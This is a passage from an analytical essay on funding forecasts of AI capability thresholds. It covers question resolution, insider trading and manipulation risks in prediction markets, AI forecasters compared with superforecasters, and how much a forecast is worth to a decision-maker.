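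Any of these would have seemed a reasonable way to ask about the threshold. A trader who moved each forecast from 20% to 35% at *b* = $1,000 would have made $560 on the question about the company and lost $208 on the question about a model, even if both trades were based on the same understanding of Anthropic's progress.

Even the "yes" could have caused an argument. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a judge who checked only those places would have answered "no".

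### Scores, evaluators and declarations

The dispute over the third question comes from the best outside evidence available. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the pace of research at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews.

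METR estimated that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, so if the total is 1.9, AI alone would account for a factor of roughly 1.7. A question that required a factor of two would have resolved as "no", although METR concluded overall that progress was about twice as fast.

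A single benchmark is easier to check than an index, but it is weaker evidence of whether a model has crossed a threshold. Hossain and colleagues point out that benchmarks go out of date quickly, leak into training data and test only narrow abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written by METR staff, similarly finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Even when a question about a test score has an exact answer, a security team may still not know whether the model can break into a well-defended network.

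An independent evaluator can look at more than scores, but needs the company's permission to see the evidence and may not give a clear yes or no. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

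Individual evaluators may also give their own views. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, as saying before Anthropic's announcement that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. A question that resolves on METR's view would have to specify whether that means a formal report or a statement by an employee.

Company declarations are public and dated, and they trigger the extra safeguards, so they are the best source for a funder who wants to know when those safeguards will start. But the company chooses when to make the declaration and can change the threshold first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Question writers therefore have to specify which version of the policy counts.

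Uncertainty about the ruling affects the forecast long before the judge rules. If traders expect the judge to get the answer wrong 10% of the time, a market on an event with a 3% chance would trade at about 12%, and readers would think the danger was four times as great as it is. Research also becomes less valuable to traders. In the running example, research that points to either 35% or 12.5% is worth $33 to a trader at *b* = $1,000, but only $18 if the judge is wrong 10% of the time.

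A bad ruling again does the most damage to scoring-rule subsidies, because they pay for the research that the ruling can make worthless. Liquidity providers still receive their rewards whatever the judge decides. One bad ruling has little effect on a tournament with many questions, but in AI Digest's survey, a single disputed answer nearly doubled the average Brier score across three threshold forecasts.

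Careful rules would prevent much of this. For the running question, they should specify whether a securities filing counts as an announcement, whether the developer can rely on models it hasn't built yet, and how the question resolves if the developer says only that it "cannot rule out" the capability. A funder that cares about several of these possibilities can ask a separate question about each.

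Hossain and colleagues also propose letting the traders' evidence settle the question. For a cyber threshold, each piece of evidence might be a test target that the model either breaks into or doesn't. After traders have submitted a set number of these results, a program draws the answer at random, with odds that depend on the share of the evidence on each side. If the model breaks into 60 of 100 targets, one possible setting gives "yes" an 88% chance.

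Traders can then influence the answer by choosing what to file. In this example, replacing one failure with a success raises the chance of "yes" to 90%. Hossain and colleagues prove that traders can gain only a little by withholding evidence. Their design works best for comparing models that anyone can use, and would be much harder to apply to an unreleased model that outsiders can't test.

### Should the money go to insiders?

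An outsider who spends $500 on research into a threshold may be competing with people who have far better evidence. Anthropic gave METR data on how it trains models, test scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's performance. But the public version of METR's findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted this evidence to protect information that could speed up other developers.

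Anthropic's August risk report shows how much this can matter. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true factor could plausibly be above two. A reader of the private version would have known how close the company was to its threshold.

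Paying such people could improve the forecast, which is what the funder wants. If an employee traded six months before an announcement, a security team might get the warning it needs. But an employee who is certain of the answer can earn almost the whole subsidy by trading the night before. In the Astra case, trading on OpenAI's conclusion would have given everyone else less than a day's notice.

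Many suspected cases look like this. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes six new Polymarket accounts that made about $1.2 million after buying contracts for as little as 10 cents in the hours before the US and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. The paper also lists several OpenAI product launches among the events on which people may have traded with inside information.

The type of subsidy determines who loses money to insiders. In Hanson's market, the funder pays the insider, and a researcher who bought yes contracts earlier still makes a profit. In an order book, the traders who post quotes pay, so they may leave or demand larger rewards. A tournament with many questions is the least attractive to insiders, because knowing one answer earns few points.

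Employees also face legal risks. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026) reports that US authorities accused a Google engineer of making more than $1 million on Polymarket by betting on what people searched for on Google. In September, the engineer asked a court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

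People outside the company can have the same information. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes an accounting firm employee in a position similar to that of METR's staff, who saw Anthropic's unredacted data. A funder that bars a developer's employees from trading should therefore also bar the developer's evaluators and contractors.

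A ban by an employer or an exchange works only if somebody can identify the traders. From 29 January 2027, a new US rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). Exchanges do look into small trades. In October 2026, for example, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly picked the next White House press secretary (Scripps News, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary*, 2026).

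Researchers have also tried to detect insider trading from price and account records. Nechepurenko cites an analysis by Mitts and Ofir, who screened more than 210,000 combinations of accounts and markets on Polymarket and estimated that suspicious trades had earned about $143 million in two years. The trades they flagged won 69.9% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of insider trading because profitability was one of their criteria for flagging trades.

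Nechepurenko's own measure is the share of a market's total price movement that happens before the news becomes public. If the running question opened at 20%, reached 60% just before the announcement and then resolved as "yes", the score would be 0.5, because half the movement came before the news. A funder hopes for a high score, but good research and leaks can both produce one, so the measure can't be used to distinguish a successful subsidy from a leak.

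The measure has other limits: it can be calculated only after a question resolves, and the original version didn't cover questions about whether something will happen by a certain date. Most documented cases of suspected inside trading involve questions of this type, and the running question is one too. Nechepurenko has since proposed a version for such questions. In a pilot study of 725 markets that used approximate times for the news, the original measure failed to distinguish them from a comparison group. Nechepurenko concluded that investigators would also need information about the accounts, such as how new they were and where their money came from.

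For a public market, the safest policy is to exclude insiders, verify traders' identities and hold back large payouts until someone has checked them. This loses some information, but a subsidy that mostly rewards employees for trading a few hours early would provide very little warning and could get them fired.

### Profiting from changing the answer

Some insiders can bring an announcement forward or delay it, as well as predict it. This kind of manipulation is an old worry about prediction markets. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) describes how the US Congress stopped a proposed market on terrorism because people feared it would give terrorists another reason to attack.

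Di and colleagues study two employees, Alice and Bob, who work on a project and also bet on whether it will succeed. Each week they choose whether to work hard, which changes the chance of success, and then they trade. If they neither gain nor lose anything from working hard, apart from its effect on their bets, they may give false forecasts and slack off to win a bet. If they do gain or lose something, and the amount is within a suitable range, the market doesn't change their behavior, and they forecast honestly.

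That result is only partly reassuring, because when effort is costly in this model, Alice and Bob don't work hard with or without the market. They forecast honestly, but the project still suffers. Di and colleagues also prove their results only for two people over two or four rounds, in a market based on the Brier score, where each person assumes the other doesn't plan ahead.

The incentive to change an outcome depends on how many contracts a person holds. Someone who moves the running question from 20% to 35% at *b* = $1,000 buys 767 contracts. If that person can then raise the chance of an announcement by ten percentage points, the contracts gain $77 in expected value. At *b* = $8,200, the gain is $629. Few people would risk a job at a leading AI company for either amount. The same ten-point increase would be worth $100,000 to someone holding a million contracts.

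A funder can limit this danger with Hanson's market maker, because traders as a group can't win more than its maximum loss. The market maker also pays less for delay than for an early announcement. At *b* = $8,200, with an opening forecast of 20%, traders can win up to $13,200 in total if the developer makes the announcement and only about $1,800 if it doesn't. The smaller reward for delay helps because an employee who postponed a finding until after the deadline could also postpone the safeguards that depend on it.

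Liquidity rewards don't limit how much anyone can win. The more offers they attract, the larger the position someone can build, so they create the greatest danger of interference if they succeed. Prize pools limit winnings to the size of the prize, and spreading the prize over many questions makes it less profitable to interfere with any one of them.

The operator could also limit how much each person can trade. Di and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this reduces manipulation, but note that it can stop informed traders from revealing everything they know. Another design they cite never rewards harmful actions, but its cost rises with the number of participants.

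The wording of the question also affects whether traders can profit by causing harm. In a market on whether any model will reach a certain test score, a trader could spend $2,000 on computing power, produce the score and collect the winnings, which might even be useful. But in a market on whether an AI agent will shut down a hospital's computers, a trader could profit by causing the attack. Questions about announcements and controlled tests avoid paying for damage, but traders would still have an incentive to influence the people who run the tests.

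US law restricts contracts on some of the more dangerous questions. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, can block a contract involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity illegal under federal or state law if it considers the contract contrary to the public interest. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* lists these categories.

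In June 2026 the CFTC proposed replacing a broad ban with a review process (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations*, 2026). According to Lofchie's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*, a contract "involves" a listed activity under the proposal if its settlement depends on something that happens within that activity.

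The CFTC approved its final public-interest rule for prediction markets on 4 December. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) describes a two-step test. The CFTC first decides whether a contract involves a listed activity. If it does, the commission weighs benefits such as better price information against the risks of manipulation and insider trading. It must start a review within ten days of the contract's listing and can take up to 90 days. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

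If the final rule keeps the proposed definition, a contract on an AI attack against a hospital would probably need a full review, because it would settle on a crime. The running question would probably pass at the first step, because it settles on a company's statement, which isn't a listed activity. In that case, this rule wouldn't require the CFTC to consider whether the developer's employees could profit from it.

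## What else the money could buy, and who uses the forecasts

Even a legal subsidy that is well protected against insiders can be a poor purchase, because the funder could buy forecasts directly. AI systems now produce them for a few dollars each, while a panel of experts costs tens of thousands of dollars. Whether subsidized or bought directly, a forecast is worth paying for only if it might change what somebody does.

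### An $8 forecast

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, run by a program that guides it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) asked one built by FutureSearch, Dan Schwarz's company, whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, used $8 of credits, cited 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) gave 5% to 10%.

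Nobody will know the answer until 2040, and similar forecasts could all be wrong. But a funder also cares about price. At $8 each, weekly forecasts on the running question until the end of 2027 would cost about $450, less than the $500 that one trader spends on research in the earlier examples. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of human superforecasters would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take several weeks.

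### AI systems against people

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, runs a test called ForecastBench. Half the questions come from data series, such as stock prices, and half from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

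That comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

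On the platform questions, forecasters also receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters tested by 11 August had done worse than that price, and that none had clearly beaten it. The superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came close. So a forecaster can score very well on these questions by repeating the public price, though an obscure threshold question may have no good price to repeat.

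Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. On a yes-or-no question, that gap is like giving the correct answer a probability of 50.1% instead of 50%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, which is like giving the correct answer 61% instead of 50%. In the summer of 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

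The results have changed some sceptics' minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew a year-old claim that AI models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By then, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville discloses working with Preseen.

### Long-range questions about AI

These tests show little about how well AI systems forecast AI capability thresholds years ahead. The questions in *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus's report on an earlier round, all resolved between January and May 2026. ForecastBench starts ranking systems on its main leaderboard 50 days after they submit forecasts.

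AI progress has also been unusually hard to forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems with a $1 million prize each. AI agents solved one in September. A single miss like this proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a shared bias.

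If people and AI systems have the same bias, a funder can't find it by checking one against the other. Some of that bias may come from ordinary good practice. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sensible for most questions, but it could push a forecast too low when AI is improving quickly.

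Alexander reports that AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A funder considering a safeguard needs conditional forecasts of how much harm to expect with the safeguard and without it.

### Cheap research and cheap entries

AI forecasters could make a scoring-rule subsidy much less expensive. In the earlier example, covering $500 of research required a *b* of about $15,000, with a maximum loss of $24,100. If an AI system could do equally informative research for $8, *b* would only need to be about $240, and the maximum loss would be about $390.

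But the funder could then buy the research for $8 without running a market. Suppose it opens a market at 20% with *b* = $15,000, and an AI forecaster correctly estimates 12.5%. The first trader to run that system expects to make $295 from an $8 purchase. The funder can avoid this by running a few AI forecasters itself and opening the market at their combined estimate, so that the subsidy pays only for what traders can add.

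It has also become cheap to submit forecasts that add no information. *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, a Metaculus announcement, offers bot makers a 30-minute set-up guide, free AI and search credits, and a share of $50,000 in prizes. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, reports that the top 15 prize winners in one tournament spent about $1.40 per question, and the lower half of the winners spent about $0.50.

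At those prices, rewards for participation are easy to exploit. SciCast gave away $1,500 in gift cards in each random draw. If a bot can write a forecast for 50 cents, adding entries is profitable until the draw has about 3,000. SciCast's limit on each person's winnings would do little to stop this, because one person could open many accounts. Metaculus pays bot makers for accuracy, so they earn much less by flooding a tournament with copied answers.

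### A hundred copies of one model

Averaging many forecasts helps most when the forecasters make different mistakes. If *n* equally good forecasters make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

A hundred forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as two independent forecasters, and with a correlation of 0.9, they count as 1.1. Running one model 100 times evens out the random differences between runs, but every run has the same training and probably finds much of the same news. A funder should count the result as one source, even if it comes from 100 accounts.

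Metaculus's summer results show how little extra bots can add. The team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, while a team of the ten best trailed by 0.26. The larger team also included many weaker bots, so the comparison isn't a pure test of duplication. Successful bot makers often combine models from different companies. The maker of one open-source bot included xAI's Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with the other models' forecasts.

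Copies are a particular problem for any scheme that pays for agreement. Reciprocal scoring, for example, relies on its two groups being unable to coordinate. If members of both groups consult the same AI model, they can agree without communicating. If the model's answer is 12% and everyone submits it, they all earn the full reward, even if the right figure is 35%.

### Paying a panel

A funder can also choose forecasters and pay them directly. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, guaranteed its superforecasters $1,000 each and added bonuses for individual accuracy. Members of the public got $5 plus bonuses for an introductory survey and $10 for the main one. With a guaranteed fee, a specialist doesn't have to risk money or wait until 2028 to be paid. But the funder pays even if the specialist does little work, so it has to choose people carefully.

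The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. At $1,000 each, a panel of that size would cost $68,000, plus the cost of running it. The institute asked for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median forecasts were:

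| Situation | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent users from bypassing safeguards and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

A prediction market would be poorly suited to producing these numbers. Correcting a forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% earns a trader very little, and most of the conditions will never be met, so the market would have to refund most of the bets.

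Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model met that condition almost immediately, by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' figures then implied a fivefold increase in risk.

A later panel didn't forecast such an increase. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had matched the top virologists. The median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The panels had different members and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it is a reason to be careful about basing a policy on the 1.5% figure.

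Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to predict the results of a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI's effects on biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and others only the internet. The panel's median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet-only group. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

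So forecasters expected AI to pass a difficult virology test later than it did, and to help beginners in a laboratory more than it did. A funder can't correct both errors by raising every forecast about AI. The trial comes closer than the test to Anthropic's lower biological threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical training. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

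The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 16% for the AI group and 8% for the internet group. The virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. This is some evidence for choosing forecasters by their track record rather than specialist knowledge, but the groups were small and this was only one trial.

Learning the results had a modest effect on the panel. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved closer together. The panelists had also seen each other's forecasts, so the trial may not have caused all of that narrowing.

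The institute also runs a panel on AI, LEAP, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which asked about AI in science and medicine, had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people working in industry.

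The panel's early results again show forecasters underestimating AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that AI's benchmark scores had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations by late 2025. The panel's ninth wave asked about global catastrophes and cybercrime, and its tenth about potential benefits, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. As more questions resolve, the institute can learn which members forecast AI well, and a funder could then hire them for threshold questions.

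### How far a forecast has to move

Suppose a funder must decide this month whether to spend $3 million on finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. The work would take a year, so it would come too late if a model reaches a top cyber threshold in 2027, but it would prevent $10 million in damage if a model gets there during 2028. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

The expected benefit is $10 million times the probability, so the project breaks even at 30%. At 20%, it is worth $2 million, and the funder should turn it down. A new forecast of 29% wouldn't change that decision, so it would be worth nothing for this purpose, however accurate it was. At 35%, the project is worth $3.5 million, and the funder gains $500,000 by approving it.

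The funder has to decide whether to buy the research before knowing the result. As before, suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the research points to 35% and a two-in-three chance that it points to 12.5%. The expected gain is one-third of $500,000, or about $167,000, which is the most the funder should pay for the forecast.

The same research can be worth much more, or nothing at all, if the safeguard has a different price:

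| Cost of the safeguard | Break-even probability | Choice at 20% | Finding that changes the choice | Most the forecast is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | Build | None | $0 |
| $1.5 million | 15% | Build | 12.5% | $167,000 |
| $2 million | 20% | Either | Either | $500,000 |
| $3 million | 30% | Don't build | 35% | $167,000 |
| $4 million | 40% | Don't build | None | $0 |

The information gain is identical in every row, so a funder can't judge a forecast's value from its accuracy alone.

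The running question closes on 1 January 2028, just after the safeguard would be ready, so the funder needs a separate question about 2028. The funder also needs the forecast this month. A market that reaches 35% next summer might get an excellent score, but by then the funder would already have turned the project down.

The value of a forecast also depends on whether the decision-maker would follow it. If there is only a 1-in-25 chance that the funder's board would do so, the forecast's maximum value falls from $167,000 to about $6,700. That is less than the expected cost of a market maker with *b* = $15,000, enough to cover the $500 of research, which is about $7,500 if the market stays open until the answer is certain.

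Some safeguards are worth buying at almost any plausible forecast. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, protections on AI models and screening of DNA orders would cut the annual risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, according to the biology experts' median estimates. If an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, that reduction is worth $8.5 billion a year. If the two measures cost $100 million a year, they would break even at a 1.2% chance of AI becoming that capable. Learning whether the chance is 20% or 35% therefore wouldn't change the decision to buy them.

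### The dispute over forecasting grants

In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, called for an end to forecasting grants from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money where it does the most good. Abramovitch estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and saw no clear evidence that the spending had improved decisions. By comparison, charities that distribute malaria nets can cite the lives they have saved.

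Abramovitch also argued that if forecasting were very useful, most of the money would go to forecasting teams or to subsidies for markets on important questions. Instead, much of it had gone to platforms and tools. That is a stronger reason to change what the grants pay for than to end them.

Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has closed its Forecasting Fund, which granted $15.9 million in 2025 and has been inactive since 30 March 2026. It still makes forecasting grants through other funds, including one focused on AI. Forecasting projects may therefore have to compete for grants with other ways of making AI safer, which is harder than competing only with each other.

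In a reply to Abramovitch, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive defended the grants but conceded that forecasting had fallen far short of early hopes and that experts and superforecasters often underestimated AI progress. The chief executive also argued that paying suitable people directly is often more useful than prediction markets, which provide poor incentives for forecasting distant or unlikely events and discourage traders from explaining their reasoning. The institute depends on such grants, so it has an interest in this argument, but theory and experience with markets support it on long-range questions.

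The reply listed several ways in which the institute's work had influenced decisions, most of them confidential. Outsiders can check only some of the claims that the institute and others make about who uses forecasts:

| Claimed use | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| The institute's work affected AI companies' safety policies | Very little, because the details are confidential |
| It advised senior US national security officials | Very little, for the same reason |
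| Its tournament on existential risks helped inspire a grant program for better AI benchmarks | The program's public description cites the tournament, but doesn't prove it made a difference |
| Major reports on AI for policymakers cite its research | The citations, but not whether anyone acted on them |
| News organizations report Polymarket's odds on wars and the economy | The articles, but not what readers did |

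Even a forecast known to have influenced a decision might not have improved it. One critic of the reply argued that superforecasters' low estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI could have made companies' safety policies worse. Judging that would require knowing what the companies would otherwise have done and whether the forecasts were right.

It is easier to verify that forecasts were published where anyone can score them later. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group that monitors American democracy, shows probabilities from experts, Metaculus users and three AI forecasting companies, along with the AI systems' reasons. Readers can see which questions have since resolved. This makes the forecasters accountable, but it doesn't show that the forecasts changed a decision.

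### Accurate forecasts that nobody uses

In an Asterisk essay, Schwarz divides the potential benefits of prediction markets into five kinds: monitoring risks, interpreting news, planning for policy changes, holding leaders to their claims and producing information that nobody else has. For interpreting news, planning for policy changes and holding leaders to their claims, Schwarz found that busy markets were accurate but saw no evidence that anyone was taking notice of them. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, but Schwarz, its former chief technology officer, writes that they have had "minimal institutional impact".

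Part of the reason is that other people often supply the same information. Federal interest rates account for 85% of the money traded in the markets that help readers interpret news, but futures prices and professional economists already forecast those rates. Kalshi's weekly COVID markets covered a subject that health agencies cared about, but Schwarz found no hospital system or government disease agency that used them. The markets averaged only $8,000 in trading, too little to make them credible.

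Schwarz thinks markets are most useful for monitoring risks that are already in the news. During the 2026 war with Iran, for example, energy traders and shipping companies had good reasons to follow the odds, which mainstream news outlets reported. But Schwarz found no news stories that originated with a market, because a subject has to be prominent before it attracts enough traders. A funder who wants early warning of an AI threshold needs the forecast before the subject is prominent.

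Schwarz expects people to get more of their forecasts from chatbots, which can explain an answer, respond to follow-up questions and discuss what to do about it. But people may still reject a forecast, whoever supplies it. Alexander, an enthusiast for AI forecasting, asked two systems how likely the US and China were to agree to a treaty to slow AI development, with technical checks on data centers. Their answers were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose political allies were putting money and energy into the idea, decided that the systems were probably not good at this kind of question.

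Alexander may be right, since neither system has much of a record on questions like that. But people can always find a reason to dismiss a forecast after seeing that they dislike it. Before paying for a forecast, a funder could ask the people who would use it to write down when they will decide, what probability would change their decision and which kinds of forecaster they would believe. In the software example, they would write "this month" and "30%". If they won't commit to any figure, the funder could spend the money on fixing the software instead.
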